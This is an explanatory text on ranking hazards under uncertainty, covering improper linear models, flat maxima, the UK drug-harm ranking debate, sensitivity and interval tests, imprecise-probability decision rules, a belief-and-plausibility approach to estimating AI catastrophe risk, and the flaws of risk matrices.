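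Lists of measures also go wrong when the measures depend on one another. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems* (Cox, 2009) shows that buying from the top of a ranked list until the money runs out conflicts with choosing the set of measures with the greatest benefit when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated. Suppose two alarms rely on the same untested sensor, which has a 60% chance of working. Each alarm avoids 10 units of harm if it works, so each has an expected value of 6, while a fire door avoids 5 for certain. An organisation with money for two measures that ranked them by expected value would buy both alarms and have a 40% chance of avoiding no harm at all. One alarm and the door avoid 11 units on average instead of 12, but never fewer than 5. An organisation that could not survive a year without protection would do better with one alarm and the door.

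A measure that protects against several hazards at once is easy to miss on a list of hazards. Suppose backup power would cut all four hazards in the running example by 30%. It would avoid 6.15 units a year, while halving hazard A would avoid 5. But backup power would avoid only 3 units from hazard A, so if a separate manager buys protection for each hazard, each may reject it in favour of something more specialised. The benefits of different measures also don't add up, because backup power would avoid only 4.65 units once the plant has halved hazard A. The analyst therefore has to compare sets of measures.

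### When equal weights are good enough

Estimating every input carefully takes time and money, and sometimes a crude score does almost as well. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who studied linear models. These predict an outcome by multiplying several scores by weights and adding the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases, while an improper one uses weights chosen some other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal.

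Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared both kinds with human judges. In one study, the task was to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using the students' test scores, their college grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome in three of the studies.

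| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The admissions committee's figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 Oregon students. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative. On average, even these random weights predicted better than the judges did in all three studies.

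Fitted weights did better than equal weights in the first study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores. In the second, with only 90 students for 10 scores, equal weights did slightly better. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per score to beat equal ones, and for rare hazards there may be no cases at all.

Crude weights can work because two weighted sums of the same scores often put things in nearly the same order. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated scores on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8. But the scores must be relevant and on comparable scales, and people must know whether a higher value on each score is better or worse. A higher value on each score must also predict a higher outcome, whatever the other scores are. Dawes adds that the result seems to hold as long as the scores aren't negatively correlated with one another. If $X$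 and $Y$ have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.5, and at −0.8 it is zero.

That last condition often fails for frequency and severity, because the worst disasters tend to be rare. Multiplying frequency by severity ranks hazards in the same order as adding their logarithms with equal weights. For the four hazards in the running example, these logarithms have a correlation of −0.74, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Doubling the weight on severity changes the order from A, B, C, D to B, A, D, C, while doubling the weight on frequency instead changes it to A, C, B, D. Rough weights are safer for combining kinds of harm that tend to occur together, such as injuries and property damage in fires.

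Dawes's comparison was also with unaided human judgement, which is a low standard. A correlation of 0.60 leaves 64% of the variation in grades unexplained. Dawes also discusses a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model based on the features did. Dawes concludes that experts are good at deciding what to look at and much worse at combining that information. A panel that rates frequency and severity separately may therefore give better information than one that ranks hazards directly.

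Dawes also describes a public decision in which there were no past outcomes to fit weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, and opponents said these would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping an attacker, injuring the person shot and endangering bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

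The choice of weights mattered less than the story might suggest. According to Dawes, the ratings ruled out all but eight bullets, because each of the rest was worse than some other bullet on either stopping power or harm and no better on the other. Any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight, and the council did not need their exact order to improve on its current bullet.

### Flat maxima

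Errors in decisions about amounts also often matter little because the payoff changes slowly around the best choice, a pattern known as a flat maximum. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) studied experiments that paid people for correct answers, and found that people could depart a long way from the best strategy and lose very little. They regarded this as a problem because the payments gave people little reason to try hard.

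In one of their examples, a person says which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. The person earns the most on average by choosing the first object whenever its chance of being brighter exceeds 50%. If all chances are equally common, using a cutoff of 25% or 75% instead lowers earnings by only about 8%. The expected loss grows with the square of the distance from the best cutoff, so small departures from it reduce earnings very little.

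The percentage makes the loss look smaller than it is. Someone who guessed without looking at the objects would still earn half a cent per answer, compared with three quarters of a cent for the best strategy. The poor cutoff loses 25% of that quarter-cent advantage. Winterfeldt and Edwards recognise this and suggest measuring losses against the range actually at stake.

Dividing a budget can have a flat maximum too. If an organisation divides its money between two equally harmful hazards, and the harm it avoids on each grows with the square root of the spending, an even split is best.

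| Overrating of one hazard | Resulting split | Loss compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 | 69% and 31% | 2% |
| By a factor of 3 | 90% and 10% | 11% |
| By a factor of 10 | 99% and 1% | 23% |

Ordinary rating errors do little damage here, but errors about unprecedented hazards can still waste much of the money. Losing even a small percentage of a programme's benefit can do a lot of harm. For a programme that saves 10,000 lives, a 2% loss is 200 lives.

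Flat maxima require a continuous range of choices, or many closely spaced options, none of which is worse than another in every case. Programmes A and B don't form such a range because the organisation must fund one or the other, and the wrong choice can be 40 units worse. A fixed limit can also let a tiny difference in a rating change the decision, for example from running a plant to closing it.

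Where these conditions hold, an organisation can choose its method partly on cost. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) challenges the view that it is a "curse" for performance to be insensitive to the choice of scoring system. If several systems perform about equally well, people can pick the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

### The drug-harm ranking

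Even an accurate ranking doesn't always settle a decision, as critics of a British ranking of drugs have argued. Under the United Kingdom's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the government puts controlled drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. The psychiatrist David Nutt chaired the government's advisory council on drugs until October 2009, when the home secretary dismissed him after he publicly compared the harms of legal and illegal drugs. He then founded an independent committee, which produced its own ranking.

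*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports a one-day workshop at which committee members and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100 and a drug that did no harm scored 0. The group then weighted each criterion by judging how much the difference between 0 and 100 mattered. In the resulting harm score, 46% of the weight is on harm to users and 54% on harm to others.

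| Drug | Points from harm to users | Points from harm to others | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Powder cocaine scored 27 and tobacco 26. With the same ratings, alcohol would stay first until harm to users received about 69% of the weight, so its rank doesn't depend on the exact balance between the two kinds of harm. *MCDA Comparison of Drug and Alcohol Harms in the UK* (2010), the same researchers' summary on their committee's website, says that comparing the harms allows a more objective assessment of them "in relation to their current controls".

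Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, reject Nutt and colleagues' ranking as a basis for deciding which drugs to control. They first object that its scores mostly measure harm to users per person, but harm to others for society as a whole. Tobacco scored 26 and GHB, a sedative, scored 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The two drugs got the same rating for harm to each user, so the 170-fold difference in user numbers hardly affected the scores.

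Adding the scores also leaves out how harms interact. Caulkins and colleagues compare a substance that people depend on but that does no other harm to water, and a poison nobody wants to take to arsenic. Neither is much of a social problem, but a dangerous drug that people can't stop taking is. A weighted sum scores dependence and danger separately, so it misses the effect of combining them.

The critics' most important objection would apply even if the scores were perfect. Governments choose between policies, so they need to know how much each policy would change the harm. Suppose a legal drug causes 70 units of harm and a ban would reduce this to 65, because a black market would replace much of the legal one. A second legal drug causes 30 units, and a ban would reduce this to 10. Banning the second drug would avoid four times as much harm, although it is less than half as harmful. The critics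 say that alcohol might be the right choice if a genie offered to remove all the harm from one drug, but that a ban on alcohol would not remove all of its harm.

A drug's current harm also depends on current law. A banned drug may look less harmful than a legal one because the ban keeps the number of users down, or more harmful because of violence between dealers. The same policy can have different effects in different places. Alcohol prohibition led to gang violence in the United States in the 1920s but does not do so in Saudi Arabia today.

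Decisions about different drugs also affect each other, as Cox found for safety measures. On the 2010 scores, a rule that banned every drug above 40 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine. Since people can easily make crack from powder cocaine, the ban would achieve little.

Caulkins and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a table that has a column for each kind of harm. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for its harm under current law and another for its expected harm under a different law. The table would contain the right quantities, but filling in the second row requires forecasting how users and dealers would respond, so it may well be less accurate than the panel's scores for present harm.

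According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that his group's model, first published in 2007, was imperfect but "good enough to be useful". He also argued that governments already reduce each drug's harms to a single point when they classify it, so politicians are used to working with such estimates. Another commentator thought the model was valuable because later researchers would improve it. Caulkins and colleagues stood by their criticism.

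Nutt's reply is strongest for deciding whether a government has classified drugs consistently, which is a narrower question than whether to ban a drug. If a government says that its penalty classes reflect how harmful each drug is, a ranking of harm can show where they don't, provided it measures the kind of harm the government means. It wouldn't show which penalties would reduce harm the most.

A ranking also has to reach people willing to act on it. Room and Lubman (2010), in *Politics and science in classifying the dangers of drugs*, describe a gap between what experts recommend and what governments accept. For example, an expert committee of the World Health Organization twice proposed looser international controls on dronabinol, a form of the main active ingredient in cannabis. Stevens and Measham, who observed British drug policy from inside the civil service and the government's advisory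 council, describe a ratchet, in which research can lead to tougher drug laws but rarely to more lenient ones. Where that holds, even good evidence that a drug is less harmful than its class suggests usually won't change the law.

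## How is a ranking tested, and what can be decided if it fails?

People have to act on a ranking without knowing the true expected harms, but they can work out how wrong the ratings would need to be to change the order or a choice based on it. Some tests take a few minutes with a calculator, while others need each rater's answers or a computer simulation.

### Break-even values

An input's break-even value is the value at which two hazards swap places in the ranking if nothing else changes. In the running example, hazard A has an expected harm of 10 units a year and B has 8. A falls behind B if A's severity drops below 80 (since 0.1 × 80 = 8), A's frequency drops below 0.08 a year, B's severity rises above 1,000, or B's frequency rises above 0.0125 a year. Each of these changes is by a factor of only 1.25. A single input would have to be wrong by a factor of 5 for C to overtake A, and by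 a factor of 20 for D to do so.

An analyst can find these values without estimating how large the errors are, and then judge whether each is plausible. Panels often err by a factor of 2 or 3, so A's lead over B is insecure. A 20-fold error in one input would be unusual for an ordinary hazard.

However, the test changes only one input at a time. If A's frequency and severity are both 6% too high and B's are both 6% too low, that is enough to reverse their order. Even A and D swap places if all four of their inputs are wrong in the same directions by a factor of a little over 2.

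The break-even value at which the best choice changes can differ from the one at which the ranking changes. With the listed values, backup power that cuts the expected harm from all four hazards by 30% is a better buy than halving the expected harm from hazard A at the same price. Halving A would be better if its expected harm were above 15.75 units. A ranks first on both sides of that value, so an analyst who tested only the ranking would miss the change.

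### Changing the severity scale

Renumbering ordinal severity scores can reverse the ranking of two hazards, as it did with the five-level form. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives first-order stochastic dominance as the general condition for a ranking to stay the same under every renumbering. For each level of harm, one hazard must be at least as likely as the other to exceed that level.

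Only two of the six pairs in the example pass. A is more frequent and more severe than C, and B is more frequent and more severe than D. For each of the other four pairs, some renumbering will reverse the order.

This test is too strict for severities in loss units, because it allows scales on which a loss of 800 is barely worse than a loss of 40. A milder version raises every severity to the same power $k$. The order A, B, C, D then holds for any $k$ between about 0.54 and 1.11, which excludes the regulator's exponent of 1.2 for accidents with many deaths. With $k$ = 1.2, A scores 25 and B scores 30, so a moderate aversion to large accidents changes which hazard comes first.

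Neither version checks the ratings. If the panel wrongly judged A to be more severe than C, changing the scale won't reveal it.

### Leaving out a rater

An average can depend heavily on one person's answers. Suppose the listed severities of A and B are the averages of five raters' judgements.

| Rater | Severity of A | Severity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 400 |
| 2 | 80 | 500 |
| 3 | 80 | 600 |
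| 4 | 80 | 700 |
| 5 | 80 | 1,800 |
| Average | 100 | 800 |

Without rater 1, the averages are 80 and 900, and B leads A by 9 units to 8. A stays first if any other rater is left out instead. Rater 1 may still be right, since they may be the only one who has seen such an accident. The analyst should ask rater 1 for the reasons behind the rating before discarding it.

Dropping one rater at a time can't detect a mistake that all the raters share. It is also nearly useless for large panels, because no single member can move the average much. Leaving out whole groups is more informative. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, dropping one forecaster would hardly have changed a median, but switching from the experts to the superforecasters reversed the order of AI and nuclear war.

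### Simulating the ranks

A simulation can vary every input at once. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced one such method, stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, for groups that have not stated how much weight each criterion should get. The analyst tries the whole range of possible weights and records which ones put each option first. On Nutt and colleagues' drug scores, for example, crack cocaine replaces alcohol in first place once harm to users gets more than about 69% of the weight, and heroin never comes first.

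The method also draws uncertain inputs from probability distributions, and a later version, *SMAA-2*, covers every rank instead of only the first. Its main output is the **rank acceptability index**, which is the share of $N$ simulations in which option $i$ gets rank $r$:

$$b_i^r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}_i(n) = r\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the option has that rank in simulation $n$ and 0 otherwise. An expected-harm ranking multiplies frequency by severity, so the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. The earlier simulation for the rank intervals, with typical errors of a factor of 3, gives these indices for the four hazards.

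| Hazard | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 33% | 16% | 4% |
| B | 40% | 36% | 19% | 6% |
| C | 11% | 23% | 42% | 23% |
| D | 2% | 8% | 23% | 67% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) The table gives little reason to prefer A to B for first place, but D is unlikely to belong there.

These percentages depend on the error sizes the analyst chose. If the typical error were a factor of 1.5, A would come first in about 60% of simulations instead of 47%. The percentages also depend on the errors all being independent. If the panel's severity errors are shared, so that only the frequency errors can change the order, the chance that D exceeds A falls from 9% to 3%.

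No simulation can make up for a hazard missing from the list. If nobody thought of a fifth hazard that does 15 units of harm a year, A or B will still rank first in most simulations, and either answer will be wrong. The other tests have the same limitation, which an analyst can reduce only by searching for more hazards, for example in accident reports from similar plants.

### Finding the input to study

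Once an analyst has a simulation, variance-based indices can show which input contributes most to the uncertainty. The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed the best-known version in the 1990s. For a result $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

This is the share of the variance in $Y$ that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of $X_i$.

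Let $Y$ be the logarithm of the ratio between A's and B's expected harms. Suppose the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 for A's frequency (which has good records), 3 for A's severity and for B's frequency, and 10 for B's severity. B's severity then accounts for 67% of the variance of $Y$, A's severity and B's frequency for 15% each, and A's frequency for 2%. Better records of A's frequency would hardly help the analyst decide which hazard is worse.

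The shares depend on the choice of $Y$. If frequency and severity are each typically wrong by a factor of 3, each accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of one hazard's expected harm, but only 23% of the variance in the expected harm itself. The other 54% arises because the two errors multiply, and first-order indices leave it out. A total-effect index includes it, and is 77% for each input.

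As in a simulation, the analyst has to choose the error sizes, and the variance divides cleanly among the inputs only if their errors are independent. An input with a high index also isn't necessarily worth studying, because learning more about it is useful only if it could change the choice.

### Intervals

Analysts who don't trust any probability distribution for the errors can use intervals instead. Suppose they are certain only that each frequency and each severity is within a factor of 3 of its true value. The two errors can compound, so they know each expected harm only to within a factor of 9.

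| Hazard | Lowest possible | Estimate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 0.9 | 8 | 72 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 18 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

All the intervals overlap, so they don't determine the order of any pair of hazards. Even the low end of A's interval is below the high end of D's. Two hazards' estimates would have to differ by more than a factor of 81 for their intervals not to overlap, and A's estimate is only 20 times D's.

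Now suppose the severity error is the same factor for every hazard. It then cancels when we compare two hazards, and only the frequency errors remain. Each frequency could be wrong by a factor of 3, so the ratio between two hazards could be wrong by at most a factor of 9. A's estimate is 20 times D's and B's is 16 times D's, so A and B both rank above D. The order of the other four pairs remains unsettled. The intervals in the table still overlap because each describes a single hazard and can't show that two hazards share an error, so the analyst has to put bounds on the ratio itself.

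Intervals are a much stricter test than the probabilistic one. With a typical error of a factor of 3, the probabilistic test gave a 91% chance that the panel would correctly rank A above D, even though it assumed that about a third of the inputs were wrong by more than a factor of 3. The interval test assumes that no input is wrong by more than that, but it still can't establish which of the two ranks higher.

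A comparison of two hazards involves four inputs, and the interval test allows all four to be as wrong as possible in the least favourable directions. On a logarithmic scale, four errors of ln 3 add up to 4 ln 3, which is a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total is only √4 × ln 3, a factor of 9. If the errors are independent and every value within a factor of 3 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, D exceeds A only 0.7% of the time. The interval test gives that possibility the same weight as any other.

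Whether this caution is sensible depends on how the errors might arise. If different people estimated the four inputs from separate records, all four errors are unlikely to push the ranking the same way. That is more likely if the same people guessed all four after reading one alarming report about A. Intervals can also mislead if their limits are wrong. The published range for the severity of deafness, for example, was far too low because the description left out important effects.

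### Choosing from a partial order

With shared severity errors, the four hazards have a partial order. A and B rank above D, but the order of the other pairs is unresolved. An organisation that wants to remove the worst hazard can rule out D as the worst, but still has to choose among A, B and C.

An unresolved pair of hazards, which the evidence is too weak to order, is different from a tie. Lowering one estimate by 1% would break a tie by putting the other hazard ahead, but it would leave an unresolved pair unordered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the same test to distinguish having no preference between two options from judging them equally good.

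The article describes a theory that represents an opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The article compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. One argument for the theory comes from a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single assignment of probabilities to the colors explains both. The choices do make sense for someone who wants to avoid unknown odds.

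To see how this theory can guide a choice, suppose a plant expects one accident, either a fire or a chemical leak. The chance of a fire is between 30% and 70%, and the plant can afford one of three measures.

| Measure | Harm avoided in a fire | Harm avoided in a leak | Expected, if fire is 30% likely | Expected, if fire is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | 12 | 0 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Leak alarms | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
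| Extra inspector | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

**E-admissibility**, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. Sprinklers are best if the chance of a fire is above about 45%, and leak alarms are best below that. The inspector is never best, so the rule allows only sprinklers and leak alarms.

**Maximality** compares the options in pairs and rejects one only if a single rival beats it for every probability in the set. The inspector beats sprinklers when a fire is 30% likely and beats the alarms when it is 70% likely, so neither rival always beats the inspector, and all three measures survive.

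**Maximin** picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The three options' lowest values are 3.6, 3 and 4, so it picks the inspector, at 4. Savage's **minimax regret** rule, applied to the expected values, picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest. That option is sprinklers, with a largest shortfall of 3.4, compared with 5.4 for leak alarms and 4.4 for the inspector.

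Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, runs a similar comparison on bets on a coin and shows that every E-admissible option is also maximal, and that the two rules agree when there are only two options. Comparing the options' intervals is weaker than either rule. For example, a poorer sprinkler system that avoids 11 units in a fire has an expected value between 3.3 and 7.7, which overlaps with the range for the better system even though the poorer one can never do better. Troffaes therefore first removes options that can never do better than another, but even then interval comparison can leave in an option that maximality rejects.

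The choice between E-admissibility and maximality depends on how we judge options like hiring the inspector. The plant could toss a fair coin between sprinklers and alarms, which would avoid an average of 6 units of harm in a fire and 5 in a leak. Both averages are higher than the inspector's 4, which is a good argument for E-admissibility if only averages matter. But the coin toss might leave the plant with sprinklers in a leak, where they would avoid no harm. A plant that could not survive that outcome has a reason to hire the inspector, although it should then include the cost of closing down in its severity figures.

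Minimax regret has a different problem: adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones. Suppose the supplier also offers a better alarm that avoids 12 units in a leak. The largest shortfall rises to 4.8 for the sprinklers, is also 4.8 for the new alarm, and stays at 4.4 for the inspector. The rule now ranks the inspector first instead of the sprinklers, though neither has changed. Denœux finds the same kind of reversal in a choice between investments and counts it as a strong argument against the rule.

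Another approach is to split the unassigned probability evenly. Fire and leaks are each known to have at least a 30% chance. Splitting the remaining 40% equally makes fire 50% likely, and sprinklers are then best, with an expected value of 6 compared with 5 for leak alarms. But this result depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. If the analyst lists gas leaks and liquid leaks separately, the 40% is split three ways, the chance of fire drops to about 43%, and leak alarms become best.

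No rule avoids all these problems, and Troffaes concludes that the choice of rule depends on what the decision maker wants. An organisation can at least remove the options that maximality rejects, because each is worse than the same rival under every probability the organisation considers possible. It can then choose among the rest by cost or by how well it could survive the worst case.

### Elga's objection

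In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) rejects imprecise probabilities altogether. His argument uses two bets, but the same numbers fit two safety measures. Suppose the plant again expects either a fire or a leak, and the chance of a fire is now between 10% and 80%. A fire measure and a leak measure each cost 10 units, and each avoids 25 if the accident it guards against happens. Buying both costs 20 and avoids 25 whichever accident happens, for a certain gain of 5.

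A manager who assigns a single probability to a fire will buy at least one of the two measures, because the fire measure is worth buying if a fire is more than 40% likely and the leak measure if it is less than 60% likely. But when the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, a manager using E-admissibility may refuse the first measure and then the second. Refusing both gives up a certain gain, which Elga considers irrational for anyone who cares only about the money.

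Elga considers several ways to repair the theory. The manager could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, but that requires choices as exact as a single probability would, and the range was meant to avoid such exactness. The manager could also resolve to buy the second measure after refusing the first. Elga replies that the second measure has the same costs and benefits whether or not anyone offered the first, so someone who cares only about those has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

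Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both, because nothing obliges people to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. In some cases, looking ahead prevents the double refusal. A manager who applies maximin to each measure separately will refuse both, since each has a negative expected value at one end of the range. But a manager who foresees both offers will buy the first, because adding the second then guarantees a gain. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) lists the original paper's remark about a maximin rule as an error.

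An organisation that ranks hazards can meet this objection in practice by choosing its safety measures as a set. When the options are "neither", "fire only", "leak only" and "both", all four rules reject "neither" because it is worse than "both" for every probability. The objection still matters for organisations whose departments decide separately, or whose options appear one at a time over several years.

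### Belief and plausibility for AI risk

Lohn (2026) proposes another way to record ignorance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The brief argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with lack of knowledge. It recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

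The answers give values for certainty of catastrophe ($C$), certainty of no catastrophe ($N$) and ignorance ($I$), which add up to 1. Belief in the catastrophe is $C$, and the plausibility of the catastrophe is $C + I$, or everything the evidence doesn't rule out. Lohn's example is a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6.

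Lohn converts these numbers to a probability with $C/(C+N)$, which is 1/3 for the die. The formula leaves out ignorance, so very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. It gives 25% for an expert with $C$ = 0.25, $N$ = 0.75 and no ignorance, and also for an expert with $C$ = 0.001, $N$ = 0.003 and $I$ = 0.996, who knows almost nothing. Dividing the ignorance evenly between $C$ and $N$ would leave the first expert at 25% but put the second at almost 50%.

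The extra questions could help explain disagreements. For the worried and sceptical groups in the 2024 study of AI forecasters, Lohn uses estimates of 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think they don't know. Lohn notes that the groups' actual arguments suggest they also differed about the evidence for a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups the extra questions, so their actual numbers are unknown.

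Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Suppose two experts independently assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on whether the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance or as evidence against the catastrophe, and on how the analyst handles the conflict between the experts.

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
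|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule discards the conflicting evidence and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. In the last two rows, the experts conflict on 29% of the total, so Yager's rule gives a much higher plausibility.

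Discarding conflict can produce absurd rankings. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that A is the worst hazard and gives C the other 1%, while a second is 99% sure of B and also gives C 1%. C is the only hazard that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule assigns 100% belief to C being the worst. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this kind of example famous. Yager's rule would leave the worst hazard almost completely undetermined, which better describes what an analyst knows after hearing the two experts.

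Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling when they have read the same articles. This method takes a geometric mean of the experts' values for each of the three numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. After reducing each expert's certainty to reflect 30% reliability, Lohn gets a belief of 0.078 from Dempster's rule, which is higher than either expert's own. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.052, which is between the two experts' beliefs.

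The brief covers only likelihood and gives no severity scores or decision rule. Multiplying severity by one expert's belief and plausibility gives a range for expected harm. For the expert who knows almost nothing, the top of the range is about 1,000 times the bottom, so hazards rated with so little knowledge can rarely be put in a settled order. Ranking by plausibility alone would be worse, because a hazard that nobody has studied has a plausibility of 1 and would rank above any equally severe hazard with some evidence against it. High plausibility is a better reason to investigate a hazard than to rank it as more harmful, though Lohn expects that high figures may motivate stronger policy.

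Lohn acknowledges that experts asked for belief and plausibility are still putting numbers on something unknowable, and that they have had more practice with probabilities. Their answers may therefore be less accurate. The reason to ask anyway is that the answers would show whether experts disagree about the evidence or about how much evidence is missing, which a list of probabilities can't show.

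### Reporting the result

After running these tests, an analyst can group the hazards into tiers, so that every hazard in one tier ranks above every hazard in the next, and should not publish a simple numbered list. With shared severity errors and frequencies accurate to within a factor of 3, A and B form the top tier and D the bottom one. C doesn't fit in either, because it might be worse than A or less harmful than D. The report should list C separately, because a middle tier would imply an order that the evidence doesn't support.

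The report should also name the unresolved pairs, here A and B, A and C, B and C, and C and D. Labeling A and B "joint first" would suggest that they are equally harmful, when either could be several times worse than the other.

Finally, the report should state which assumption would change the result or the choice. If the severity errors aren't shared, D is no longer clearly below A and B, and all six pairs are unresolved. If the plant is choosing between backup power and halving hazard A, the report should state that halving A becomes the better purchase when its expected harm exceeds 15.75 units a year.

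## What errors do risk matrices add?

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority, often colour-coded, to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. It adds to the errors already in the ratings by replacing each rating with a broad category and by combining the categories in a way that may not match multiplying likelihood by severity.

### From two categories to a priority

This matrix covers the four hazards in the running example. Each band spans a factor of ten and includes its lower limit.

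| Events per year | Severity 10–100 | Severity 100–1,000 | Severity 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 | Medium | High (hazard A) | High |
| 0.01–0.1 | Low (C) | Medium (B) | High |
| 0.001–0.01 | Low | Low (D) | Medium |

The matrix puts no pair in the wrong order, but A is at the lower limit of both its bands. If the panel had rated A's frequency at 0.099 instead of 0.1 and its severity at 99 instead of 100, A would have dropped from high to low. Its expected harm would have fallen only from 10 units a year to 9.8.

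Hazards C and D are both rated low, although C does four times as much harm. In this grid, a hazard rated low can do from 0.01 to 10 units of harm a year. The risk analyst Tony Cox calls this problem range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Even a single cell can cover a wide range. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a cell that covers likelihoods from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and severities from 1 to 10 deaths. A hazard in that cell could cause from 0.00001 to 0.001 expected deaths a year, a hundredfold difference.

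### How much of the error comes from the grid?

Suppose one hazard does ten times as much harm as another. One analyst ranks them by multiplying each one's estimated frequency by its estimated severity. A second analyst puts the same estimates into a large grid with tenfold bands, adds each hazard's frequency and severity levels, and breaks ties with a coin toss. The table assumes, as before, that errors are independent and lognormal. It also assumes that each hazard is equally likely to be anywhere within a band on a logarithmic scale.

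| Typical error in each input | Wrong order after multiplying | Wrong order after using the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.2% | 11% |
| Factor of 3 | 15% | 20% |
| Factor of 10 | 31% | 32% |

The grid causes nearly all the error when ratings are accurate, but it adds little when ratings are very poor because the order was already unreliable. These results are close to the best a matrix can do, since each sum of levels has its own priority. Grouping the sums into three colours produces more ties.

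### Cox's theorem

Cox asked which ways of colouring a grid are consistent with ranking hazards by expected harm, meaning frequency times severity. He started with a minimal requirement called **weak consistency**, which is that every hazard in the top category (red) must have a higher expected harm than every hazard in the bottom one (green). *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the argument using scales from 0 to 1 for both frequency and severity.

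Weak consistency implies that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because frequency must fall as severity rises to keep their product the same. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Suppose a grid has three equal bands on each scale, its middle cell is green, and the cell beside it in the next higher severity band is red. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.65 is green and has an expected harm of 0.42. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.70 is red, but its expected harm is 0.245.

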